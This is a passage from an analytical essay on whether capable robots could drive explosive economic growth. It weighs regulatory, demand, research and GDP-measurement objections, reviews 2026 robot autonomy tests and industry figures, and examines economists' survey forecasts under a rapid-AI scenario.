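Research may be harder to speed up, since adding researchers may not push it past some maximum rate. Standard growth models leave out this limit, but Philip Trammell, Korinek's co-author, says in a podcast interview with Epoch AI that the omission could make forecasts too low as well as too high. Large teams are inefficient partly because people communicate slowly, and one large AI could avoid this problem by holding a whole project in a single mind.

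Shulman has looked for a process that would stop fast growth and hasn't found a good candidate. Laboratories can run many chemistry and materials experiments at the same time, and simulation can replace some of them. This argument is stronger for factories, which can copy existing designs, than for medicine, where some trials have to follow people for years.

### Governments that refuse

Governments could restrict robots even if the robots worked perfectly. Erdil and Besiroglu describe three ways: limit the largest AI training runs, require human supervision in places such as courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to keep data from AI companies. They expect limits on training to get harder to enforce. By two estimates, the computing needed to reach a given performance in image recognition has halved every 9 to 16 months. If AI in general follows the same pattern, governments would eventually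 have to monitor ordinary computers to enforce them.

Competition between states is the main reason to expect refusal to fail. Binder argues that if one country bans robots, another will allow them and grow far richer. Shulman contrasts this with nuclear power, which many countries restricted with little harm to themselves. France built cheap nuclear plants but couldn't supply the whole world with electricity, and no country lost a war because it lacked civilian reactors. By contrast, a country with a robot economy could keep growing, sell to everyone and perhaps dominate its rivals militarily.

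Even a small haven could be enough for explosive growth. Suppose a country that produces 0.5% of world output doubles its output every year while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. World growth would pass 30% a year after about six and a half years.

The first weakness in the argument from competition is that this calculation assumes the haven can get everything it needs. Only a few countries make advanced chips and the machines that print them, so their governments could hold back a haven at the start. Shulman himself notes that American export controls depend heavily on Dutch cooperation, because the leading maker of those machines is Dutch.

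Rob Wiblin, Shulman's interviewer, suggests that a state might see a rival's boom as almost a hostile act. Shulman thinks fear of falling behind could lead the great powers to agree to slow down instead of racing, and he expects them to avoid the fastest possible growth. But he doubts that they would restrict growth drastically. His example of a cautious pace is an economy that doubles every year instead of every month.

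History does not settle whether restrictions would work, either. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that Britain banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, and that smugglers defeated the bans. But Britain was trying to keep rivals from using machines that it used itself, so its failure does not show that a government would fail to ban a technology at home. Erdil and Besiroglu also compare AI with nuclear weapons, which spread despite arms control. Yet fewer than a dozen states have nuclear weapons after eighty years, so the comparison also shows that restrictions can work for a long time.

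Private companies might hold back too. Erdil and Besiroglu leave open whether early failures could make AI so unsafe that using it loses money. If so, each company would have its own reason to be cautious, and no treaty would be needed.

In the Foundation for American Innovation post, Hammond objects more broadly that 30% growth in a rich country would require new political institutions and massive violations of property rights. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and peaked at 15%, to show that an economy can add capital quickly. Hammond replies that China started from a much lower base. Growth from robots copying existing factories would resemble China's more than he allows, since neither requires new inventions. But the factories would need land, and he is right that planning and property law could block them.

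Erdil and Besiroglu rate regulation "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. The top of the range covered by "unlikely", about one in three, seems more reasonable than the bottom, because governments could prevent explosive growth without stopping the robots, by holding growth to 20% a year. Voters might accept such rules more readily than a complete ban, since a country's output would still double in under four years. Wiblin adds that people tend to care more about safety as they get richer. Trammell sees some truth in this, since richer societies spend a larger share of their income on medicine, but he warns that very attractive new products could have the opposite effect.

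### Who would buy the output?

If robots take all the jobs, workers have no wages to spend. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners. Machines take over both jobs. The owners want only ten fish and ten coconuts each, so most of the machines stand idle and output falls.

He turns this into a formula:

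output = basic spending / (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

Suppose workers receive 60% of income and spend 90% of any extra, while owners receive the rest and spend 20% of any extra. Together they spend 62% of extra income. If they also spend 38 regardless of income, output is 38/0.38, or 100. If automation cuts workers' share to 5%, the two groups together spend only 23.5% of extra income. Lower prices raise the spending that doesn't depend on income only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output then falls by nearly half, to 40/0.765, or about 52.

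In this version, the owners' savings disappear from the economy. When Imas lets owners invest, output holds up only if investment rises from 15% of output to more than 50%. He calls such a rise unrealistic unless there are many more profitable investments, but a robot boom would provide them. In the simple robot economy, households choose to invest about half of output because returns are so high. The slump could therefore happen only if robots were able to replace everyone but weren't worth building.

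Imas concludes that weak demand could slow growth, but that AI will probably not shrink the economy, because people keep finding new things to want and governments would probably act before output fell. He suggests a public investment fund, like the one Alaska built from oil money, that would give everyone a share of the income from capital.

Hammond thinks heavy investment would only postpone the problem. If owners spent all their income on more capital, production would outgrow consumption and profits would collapse, as they did for the builders of China's empty cities. Judging by Binder's figures, this point seems some way off, because giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. People without wages would need some other income to buy the extra output, but Shulman points out that governments already redistribute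 a large share of output, as much as half in some places.

Explosive growth doesn't require everyone to invest. Shulman points out that people who reinvested at such high returns would soon have much more to invest, and even a small automated sector, like the one Binder models in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, could eventually dominate the economy.

Investors still need a reason to keep going. Some states would want military power. Owners who want to consume more later have a weaker reason if what they want is human service. Suppose robots and robot-made goods multiply at rate g, and human services take a share h of spending. Each robot's price then falls relative to what its owner buys, by roughly h × g/σ a year, so the real return on reinvesting is

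return = g × (1 − h/σ)

With g at 60%, σ at 0.5 and h at 10%, the return is 48%. The return falls to zero when human services reach half of spending. A strong preference for human service could therefore end the boom by making further robots a bad investment. But that preference would also weaken Imas's objection, since owners would be paying wages to human waiters.

### Ideas that get harder to find

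Hammond also cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of American research halves about every 13 years. He expects the gains from extra research to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. If he is right, a singularity driven by automated research is much less likely.

Copying existing robots doesn't require research. Neither Binder's growth estimates nor Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with AI workers depends on further inventions. This is a large part of why Erdil and Besiroglu consider the objection very unlikely to succeed.

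Hammond's second criticism does apply to copying. If doubling all machines and robots falls even slightly short of doubling output, the growth rate eventually falls toward zero. He is right, but the decline can be very slow. The table ignores wear and starts with a stock of machines and robots growing at 60% a year, compounded continuously.

| Output when the stock doubles | Rise in the stock before its growth falls to 30% | Time this takes |
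|---|---|---|
| 1.93 times | about a million-fold | 33 years |
| 1.87 times | about 1,000-fold | 17 years |
| 1.74 times | 32-fold | 8 years |

The first row corresponds to Trammell and Korinek's fixed resource, which earns 5% of income. Returns would have to diminish much faster than they do in that case to prevent a boom.

A harder problem for growth by copying is that more of the same things may not make people much better off. Trammell imagines an empire whose people consume only horses. They can ride the horses, drink their milk and use their hides, but no number of horses would give them what a middle-class American has. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes growth from copying alone harder to sustain, but reply that most people are still far from the living standards of the rich, and that closing the gap requires no new technology.

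### Physical output and GDP

Physical output could double every year while gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, grows much more slowly. GDP weights each product by its price, and prices collapse when goods become abundant. Hammond gives the extreme example of a planet made of diamond, which would make diamonds as cheap as sand if people could reach it.

For example, suppose an economy has only two products, goods made by robots and live concerts given by people. At first there is one unit of each, at a price of 1. The number of goods doubles every year while the number of concerts stays the same, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Each doubling then cuts the price of goods, measured in concerts, to a quarter of its previous level.

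| Year | Goods | Price of goods | Goods' share of spending | GDP growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | |
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 33% | 34% |
| 2 | 4 | 1/16 | 20% | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 1/64 | 11% | 13% |
| 4 | 16 | 1/256 | 6% | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 1/1,024 | 3% | 4% |

The last column follows the method of American statisticians, who compare each pair of years at both old and new prices and average the results. At year 0 prices, output rises 50% in the first year, from 2 to 3. At year 1 prices, it rises 20%, from 1.25 to 1.5. The geometric average is 34%.

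After five years, the economy makes 32 times as many goods, but GDP has only doubled. Total output has risen 16.5-fold at year 0 prices and by 3% at year 5 prices. All three figures are correct, so Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP. He argues that military power and material abundance depend on how much an economy builds, whatever the goods cost.

The scarce product that limits growth could also be one that doesn't involve people. Trammell points out that new products usually start with a tiny share of spending, gain a large share as they get cheaper, and lose it again once everyone has enough. GDP growth depends mostly on products in the middle stage. Even if robots made everything, measured growth could stay modest for a while as spending kept moving to newer products that were still hard to make. He doubts that growth would stay as low as it is today indefinitely.

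Measured growth can also depend on the order in which things are invented. Two economies could begin and end with the same products, prices and tastes but invent things in a different order. Their measured growth could then differ by any amount, unless everyone has the same fixed tastes and divides spending in the same proportions at every income. Trammell still thinks growth ten times as fast as today's is more likely than not within fifty years.

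Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth would probably show up in the statistics. Revisions to GDP figures in rich countries show no consistent bias, and counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. This is good evidence against ordinary measurement errors, but the gap in the two-product example appears even when statisticians measure everything perfectly.

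Investment would narrow the gap between measured GDP growth and growth in physical output during a boom, because GDP includes new machines and factories as well as consumption. If owners spent half of all income on robots and equipment, and the amount they bought doubled each year, those purchases alone would add about 50 percentage points to GDP growth. Measured growth would fall far behind growth in physical output only if investment shrank to a small share of spending.

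## How well do robots work without people today?

Robots can now do some jobs without people, but usually only jobs they have trained for, and often with someone ready to help remotely. In a 2026 test in unfamiliar homes, humanoid robots completed 56% of the chores they tried. Factories and warehouses get useful work out of robots mainly by giving them narrow jobs.

A success rate alone is not enough for a growth model that treats robots as workers. Such a model also needs to know what it costs to get an hour's worth of human work out of a robot:

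cost = (robot's hourly cost + h × helper's hourly wage) / speed

Here h is again the share of the robot's working time that requires a person, and speed is relative to a person doing the same job. A robot that is cheap to buy can still be expensive labour if it is slow or needs a lot of help. Before robots can replace labour in general, the cost of robot labour has to be low for most kinds of physical work, including making more robots.

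### Tests in unfamiliar places

The 56% comes from Figure, a Californian company that rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its humanoid robots, controlled by an AI model called Helix 2.5, tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels there. According to a Chinese news report, 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot passed the tidying test only if it put away every one of 13 to 15 toys. A trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in even once for safety.

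The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, according to another Chinese report, 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026). With that many trials, the margin of error from chance alone is about five percentage points either way. The total uncertainty is larger, because the company ran the test itself and trials in the same home resemble one another.

The robots had not seen the homes or objects before, but Figure had already trained them on all three chores elsewhere. The test therefore measures how well a robot can use a known skill in a new place, which is easier than learning a new job. Figure cautions that it has not solved general humanoid robotics (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

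Robots do worse when the task itself is new. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, a control model that the company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2025. On benchmark tasks missing from its training, π0.5 succeeded 24% of the time on average. Its success rate on tasks it had trained for ranged from 100% at taking meat off a grill to 0% at fitting an object onto a square peg.

*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) tested real robot arms in conditions unlike those in the training data. In one set of 120 trials across eight tasks, the arm succeeded 27% of the time. It put bread on a plate in 73% of attempts and folded a towel in 47%, but it succeeded in 10% of attempts at the four tasks that required counting, such as pressing a button a set number of times.

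Newer models score higher. On the MolmoSpaces benchmark, π0.5 scores 20.5% and a smaller model derived from it scores 30.8%, according to the news tracker AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements. It completes 57.4% of tasks in RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, 10.8 percentage points above the previous best.

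In April 2026, Physical Intelligence introduced a model that it says shows the "first signs of compositional generalization" (*π0.7*, 2026), which means combining skills from different tasks to do something new. In one test, an industrial arm folded T-shirts with 80% success, although the company had collected no folding data for that arm. Experienced human operators who steered the same arm remotely did about as well on their first attempts, according to the news site The Decoder.

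The model still needs someone to guide it through the steps of a task. "You can't tell it, 'Hey, go make me some toast'," Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence said in an article that Business Ghana carried. In an early experiment with an air fryer, the model's success rate rose from 5% to 95% after a researcher spent half an hour improving the instructions. That is encouraging about the robot's physical skill, but the improvement depended on human labour.

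### How often people have to help

Small differences in reliability greatly change how much human labour a robot saves. Suppose a task takes a robot five minutes, and a person spends five minutes fixing each failure.

| Success rate | Working time between failures | Robots one person can look after |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 11 minutes | 2 |
| 95% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 20 |
| 99% | 8 hours | 100 |
| 99.9% | 83 hours | 1,000 |

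Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement, but it cuts the need for helpers by a factor of ten.

Companies get closer to these higher rates by training robots for a particular job. In a statement that Physical Intelligence published, a company that uses its models to pack orders says each new version has worked faster and failed less often, which means "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". The robots earn money for the company's customers, but people still step in when the robots fail.

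Many humanoids need more help than that. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, writes in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) that most uses of humanoids are specialised and often require teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. A robot that someone steers all the time has an h of 100%, so it doesn't add a worker to the economy, though it can move work to a safer or cheaper place.

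Home robots combine the two approaches. The company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a humanoid that will arrive with what 1X calls basic autonomy. Owners can book a remote expert to supervise it during harder chores. Salvador points out that the expert's time has to be counted when judging the robot's autonomy or cost.

Announcements can leave it unclear how much human help a robot gets. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) reports that a wheel loader from the company Actor fills dump trucks on a commercial site in Utah "without any operator inside the machine". That description would still be true if a supervisor were watching the loader from an office.

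Driverless taxis are the most mature example of machines doing a whole physical job among the public. By May 2025, Waymo's cars were carrying passengers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles (Sexton, 2025, *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*). Waymo still employs people to advise the cars remotely in confusing situations, and other workers clean, charge and repair them. If one adviser could look after 20 cars, the service would need 95% less driving labour than ordinary taxis. The cars can therefore replace most drivers well before they are fully independent.

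The taxis also show why the last few per cent take so long. Erratic drivers and extreme weather are rare on any given trip but common over the life of a car. Sexton expects humanoids to meet unusual situations too, but thinks their mistakes will be less dangerous because they are lighter and slower than cars. This is a good argument for robots that fold laundry, but a weaker one for robots that load trucks or handle sheet metal, which matter more for industrial growth.

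### Speed, working hours and cost

In Figure's videos from the home test, a robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half but took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). If a person folds a towel in 15 seconds, the robot folds towels at about a fifth of human speed.

BMW has given humanoids a longer trial. Over ten months in 2025, Figure's previous model placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Salvador puts the operating time at about 1,250 hours, which works out to about one part every 50 seconds. The plant made more than 30,000 cars with the robot's help, so the robot handled about three parts per car. BMW installed extra safety barriers and partitions and improved the factory's wireless network.

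The 1,250 hours of work in BMW's ten-month trial amount to only 17% of the roughly 7,300 hours in that period, even if a single robot did all of it. The calculation in which a robot pays for itself in six weeks assumes that it works around the clock. Because BMW's trial was a pilot, the robot might have been able to work longer, but 1,250 hours are too few to show that it could work continuously for years. The plant has since received 40 of Figure's newer robots, according to the investment research firm Sacra, and their record will be more informative.

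Robots are already fairly cheap to buy. Binder puts the price of the G1, a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, at about $13,500, and says Tesla is reportedly aiming to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month.

At $499 a month, a robot that works eight hours every day costs about $2.10 an hour. The table shows the cost of an hour's worth of human work if a remote helper earns $20 an hour. The speeds and amounts of help are illustrative because 1X has not yet put NEO into ordinary use on any scale.

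| Share of time with human help | At a fifth of human speed | At half speed | At human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $4 | $2 |
| 5% | $15 | $6 | $3 |
| 25% | $35 | $14 | $7 |
| All the time | $110 | $44 | $22 |

The cost of a robot's work depends more on its speed and how much human help it needs than on its price. If a robot works at a fifth of human speed and needs help a quarter of the time, the work a person does in an hour costs $35, and a free robot would save only $10 of that. Falling hardware prices are therefore a poor measure of progress towards robots that replace workers. The table leaves out electricity, damage and the cost of training the robot for each job.

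### How many robots there are

The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. They installed more than 600,000 that year, including 354,000 in China, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most industrial robots are mechanical arms that repeat a programmed movement in a fixed place. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) reports 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide and 1,066 in South Korea, the highest ratio of any country. South Korean factories therefore still have more than nine employees for each robot.

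Factories would have to install about 1.7 million industrial robots in a year to raise the total in use by 30%, allowing for those they retire. That is nearly three times as many as they installed in 2025. The IFR expects them to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Its forecast is good evidence that the industry does not expect a robot boom this decade. It is weaker evidence about whether a boom is possible, because it mostly extends past demand for robots that can do only a few kinds of work.

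Humanoids are far rarer. The IFR counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025 for commercial and professional use. Denain and Rivière give a higher figure for that year, 16,000, probably in part because the IFR leaves out robots under 140 centimetres tall and those sold for research or entertainment. Even starting from 16,000, production would have to grow about 2.5-fold every year to reach 1.5 million in 2030, the low end of what Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable.

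Sales figures for other robots are a poor guide to how many workers they replace. Businesses bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for moving goods, and many of those do work people used to do. Hospitals bought 8,400 surgical robots, but these are mostly tools that surgeons control, which growth models would call complements to the surgeons.

The most important job for growth is making robots, as in Ray and Mookherjee's model. Some robots already help to make others. An IFR press photograph shows robots from the Japanese manufacturer Yaskawa assembling other robots. A start-up called Almond wants its two-armed robot, Axol, to build itself. So far, Axol smooths the rough edges of spacers used in its own assembly. It learned this after Almond's team had worked for four days with Physical Intelligence's software.

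These examples cover single steps in the process. A robot also contains gears, motors, batteries and chips, which come from other factories with their own workers. A useful measure would be the hours of human labour needed to make a robot and its parts. If that number isn't falling quickly, robots are not close to reproducing themselves, however many of them work on assembly lines.

### Is control or hardware the main obstacle?

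Binder argues that robot bodies have long been good enough but lacked a competent controller. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld using split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement at great expense.

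He also expects engineers to stop designing machines that imitate human workers. Factories need dexterity partly because their designers assumed that workers would have hands. Engineers could mount a tool directly on a robot arm instead of having the arm pick one up.

Figure's home test is strong evidence that control was a large part of the problem. The company compared two models with the same design and the same training data for the three chores, except that one had first learned from Index, Figure's collection of recorded human behaviour. This raised the success rate from 9% to 56% with no change to the robot's body.

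The result also suggests that recordings of people may partly make up for the shortage of robot data. Language models learned from the text of the internet, but no comparable store of robot movements exists. Index grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, according to 腾讯科技, or some 50,000 hours a day. In two days it adds as many hours as Xiaomi's model had of robot data, although an hour of human activity is probably less useful for training a robot than an hour of robot movement.

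The variety of a robot's training data matters as well as the quantity. In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested a version of its π0.5 model trained without the data that other robots had collected in many different homes. Even with familiar kinds of objects, the share of instructions that the robot followed correctly fell from 86% to 66%.

The same methods now work for very different machines. Physical Intelligence's partners use its models to load trucks, cook and pack boxes, and they improve the models in much the same way each time. They record demonstrations, train the model, test it, and use the failures to decide what to record next. This weakens the case for Jones's slow acceleration, which is most likely if each physical job needs its own long development programme. But each of these jobs still needed its own data, and Physical Intelligence writes that robotic construction, surgery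 and warehouse work would each require "an entire company".

Investors are betting that this will change. Physical Intelligence was in talks in October 2026 that would value it at about $20 billion, although it had no revenue, according to Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*. The valuation reflects investors' hopes. How much customers will pay for the robots' work would be better evidence, but there is little such evidence so far.

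Other engineers' choices suggest that robots' bodies matter too. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the company's latest humanoid, which has touch sensors in its fingertips and cameras in its palms that feed directly into the control model. Figure would have had little reason to add them if a head camera were enough. Touch is most useful when a hand hides the object it is holding, as when fitting parts together. π0.5's failures with pegs are consistent with this, but poor training could also explain them.

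Wear is harder to judge from short tests. Sacra reports that the BMW pilot exposed reliability problems in the forearm and wrist electronics, which Figure then redesigned. Durability has a large effect on cost. A $20,000 robot that lasts 2,000 hours costs $10 per hour of work, while one that lasts 20,000 hours costs $1.

Few firms have adopted humanoids, for reasons that the IFR says include safety standards, the cost of training and maintenance, and the lack of a strong business case. It thinks humanoids need more robust manipulation before they become everyday tools. Better control would reduce some of these problems, since a robot that rarely fails is safer and needs less training for each job, but maintenance costs would be harder to reduce.

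Control has probably been the main obstacle, but it has also improved the most in 2026. Hardware will matter more as control improves, because a robot that can do a job for an hour still has to do it cheaply for years.

Forecasts of when capable robots will arrive vary widely. McCluskey expects general-purpose robots around 2030. Binder ties capable robots to AI that can do all human mental work, and wrote in August 2026 that "no one knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050". Sexton recalls the long-running joke that self-driving cars are always "five years away".

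### What robots would have to achieve

Figure's test did not cover the jobs that matter most for growth. Binder points out that an economy of self-copying factories needs robots for construction, machining and assembly, and that its growth does not depend on whether they can replace babysitters. Tests in factories, mines and building sites would therefore be more informative than tests in homes. These workplaces can be easier for robots because their owners can rearrange them, but the loads are heavier and mistakes cost more.

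If robots could start an unfamiliar job with a few days of preparation and succeed about 95% of the time, the models in which robots replace workers would start to apply to much of this work. One person could then look after 20 robots doing short tasks like those in the example above. After that, the number of robots could keep growing explosively only if each robot needed less and less help.

Robots would also have to work most hours of the week for several years. If they did an hour's worth of human work for $10 to $15, they would undercut many workers in rich countries. To replace workers in India, where the average wage is $2 to $3 an hour, they would have to work at close to human speed with almost no help.

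Finally, robots would have to do most of the work of making and repairing robots, including the gears, motors and other parts. Early signs of a change would be a steep fall in the hours of human work that go into each robot, and annual sales of general-purpose robots that more than double several years in a row, with buyers paying for the robots out of the wages they save.

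## Do economists expect slow growth even when told to assume capable robots?

Economists forecast fairly slow growth even when told to assume capable robots. Karger and colleagues asked them to suppose that by the end of 2030, robots will do physical work faster and more reliably than most people. The median economist then expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, one percentage point more than without that assumption. This counts against the idea that economists would forecast explosive growth if they accepted that capable machines were coming. It is weaker evidence of what they would forecast for an economy full of such robots, because respondents could still assume that firms would be slow to use them, and many did.

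### The rapid scenario

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The sample has 69 economists, nearly all of whom study AI or growth and technology, along with 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the questions. Only about 3% of the invited experts finished, so Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone invited.

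Respondents forecast growth with no assumption about AI, and then again for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI agents run companies as well as highly competent chief executives and finish years of research in days, weeks or months. Robots can work in any home in the world without human guidance, washing the dishes and fixing any plumbing problem. In advanced factories, they do all the tasks that require the most dexterity. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

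These machines come close to being able to do every job, but the scenario leaves out much of what a growth model needs. It caps the cost of computing at a human professional's pay but does not give the price of a robot's body or the number of robots. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do and that regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay its use. An economist could therefore accept everything in the scenario and still expect few firms to own a robot.

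### The forecasts

The table gives median forecasts of annual growth in American GDP. The last row shows the range that contains the middle half of the answers.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, no assumption | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049, no assumption | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
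| 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Middle half, 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.0–4.5% | 3.1–10.0% | 2.6–5.0% | 3.1–7.0% |

The first two rows provide little evidence about capable robots because they cover growth up to the beginning of 2030, and the scenario describes machines that exist at the end of that year. Only the forecasts for the late 2040s cover a period when firms would have had time to build and use the robots.

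For that period, the median economist expected growth of 2.0% after slow progress, 2.8% after moderate progress and 3.5% after rapid progress. Without the weighting, the last figure would be 4.0%. Economists also gave a rate that they thought growth had a 10% chance of exceeding. In the rapid scenario, the median of these rates was 7%.

AI experts expected faster growth than economists did, and a quarter of them forecast at least 10%. But their median forecast was 5.3%, far below 30%, so training in economics cannot be the main reason for low forecasts.

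A second group of experts gave similar answers. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people every month, asked a shorter version of the questions. In the rapid scenario, the median growth forecasts for the late 2040s were 4.0% among 54 economists, 5.5% among 51 computer scientists and 6.0% among 126 AI experts. The median economist on this panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but the panel economists' growth forecasts without any assumption about AI were only slightly higher than the main survey's.

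Economists' growth expectations have also changed little since before the recent advances in AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a 2018 survey in which the median economist expected world output to grow by 2% a year until 2100.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Published forecasts seem to support the view that people disagree mainly about what machines will do. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below three percentage points, and the lowest is 0.07. The other two are 18 and 30. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives nearly the same range, from 0.1 to 30 points.

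The two high figures come from models in which machines can take over all or nearly all tasks. Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation within 20 years produces the 18%, and Epoch AI's GATE model produces the 30%. Both are total growth rates, so AI's contribution is a few points smaller than Cunningham's table implies. The investment bank Goldman Sachs leaves robots and physical work out of its estimate of 1.5 points.

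The twelve low estimates are not independent. Economists at the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank applied Acemoglu's method to Europe, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, an American forecasting group, assumes like Acemoglu that 23% of exposed tasks are profitable to automate. The agreement among the twelve therefore adds less support for slow growth than their number suggests.

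The high figures are not quite forecasts either. In a comment that Cunningham quotes, Ege Erdil, the GATE paper's lead author, says he does not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. He expects growth that fast to arrive later.

Cunningham concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by dividing up the variance, a measure of spread, in economists' growth forecasts for the late 2040s:

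| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 80% |
| Disagreement about growth within the same AI scenario | 19% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The Marginal Revolution blog post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) points out that little of the variance in the survey's estimates lies between scenarios. It predicts that the survey will remain the best set of estimates for some time.

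The 0.3% makes sense because most economists expect even very capable AI to have a modest effect on growth, so disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is hardly changes their forecasts. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between about 7% and 20%. The median growth forecast is 3.5% in the rapid scenario and about 2.4% otherwise, so raising the chance from 7% to 20% would raise an economist's overall forecast by only 0.14 percentage points. If the same economist expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, that change would raise the forecast by 3.6 points.

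The calculation also understates disagreement about explosive growth, because Karger and colleagues cap growth at 10% when they measure the spread. A forecast of 30% therefore counts the same as one of 10%. If two economists give different growth rates for the rapid scenario because they imagine different robots, the method also counts that as a disagreement about economics.

Both conclusions can be right about the forecasts they cover. Published models give very different growth rates largely because their assumptions about the machines differ. The surveyed economists all read the same description of the machines, and most still forecast growth below 5%.

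### Slow adoption

In their written explanations, economists most often attribute the modest effect on growth to slow and uneven adoption. Many compare AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Some mention shortages of energy, chips and data centres. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one economist wrote about the years to 2030.

Slow adoption is a legitimate reason to forecast slower growth, since Karger and colleagues told respondents to consider it, but it is not enough to explain a forecast of 3.5%. If robots could eventually raise output tenfold and firms took 30 years to adopt them, about as long as electricity took, they would add an average of 8 percentage points a year to growth. One extra point a year for 30 years raises output by only 35%. The economists must therefore expect a much smaller eventual gain, or expect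 most of it to come after 2050.

The boom could also come and go before 2045 without appearing in the forecasts, because Karger and colleagues did not ask about growth between 2030 and 2044. One economist explained that growth would be fastest while firms were adopting AI and would slow once they had finished. Another expected AI's effect on output to have "mostly worked out" by 2050. These respondents could forecast slow growth for the late 2040s and still expect very fast growth in the 2030s.

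The economists' other answers suggest that few of them had such a boom in mind. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast for the typical household's income in 2050 is $100,000, only 24% more than in 2023 after inflation. They also expect workers to receive 45% of output, down from about 55% now. If output had grown tenfold, workers' total pay would be about eight times today's level. Typical incomes could then be as low as forecast only if a small minority of workers received almost all the gains.

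### Taking the robots literally

Shulman's less flattering explanation is that economists often picture AI that still can't do many human jobs. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says comments in surveys of AI experts show the same habit. For example, people might assume that AI still can't control robots.

The respondents' written explanations partly support Shulman. Karger and colleagues found that when respondents departed from the scenario, they most commonly assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Shulman describes this same substitution, which removes the part of the scenario that matters most for a robot workforce. Karger and colleagues do not report how many respondents made it, so it could explain many of the low forecasts or only a few.

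Even some economists who accepted the assumption of capable robots seem to have given them a small role. One wrote that robots in the rapid scenario would be good enough for advanced manufacturing and could "address labor shortages in many industries". The same economist forecast 3.5% growth in the late 2040s in that scenario, compared with 3% if progress is slow. But robots that outperform most people, and that factories could make in any number, could do more than fill vacancies.

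Respondents also said an ageing population would hold back growth even in the rapid scenario. That makes sense if few firms use robots, but if robots were widespread, a shortage of workers would be a reason to build more robots and would not limit growth for long.

Karger and colleagues also caution that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey page displayed prominently. Superforecasters relied on historical trends more than on anything else.

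Some respondents considered extreme outcomes. One economist thought growth could reach about 20% before limited resources, consumption or politics held it back. Another gave 20% as the best case for 2050, describing it as "material utopia for all", and −100% as the worst case, because of the risk of catastrophe. Karger and colleagues chose these and a few other explanations for their quality, so we can't tell from them how common such views are.

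### Weak links

The six themes economists mentioned most in explaining their GDP forecasts do not include the idea that a few human tasks will hold back the whole economy. But their job forecasts are consistent with it. In the rapid scenario, they expect the share of the labour force in care, retail, hospitality and other services to rise from 46% to 57% by 2050, while the share in construction, manufacturing and mining falls from 13% to 8%. Workers would move to the jobs that machines had not taken, as in models with weak links.

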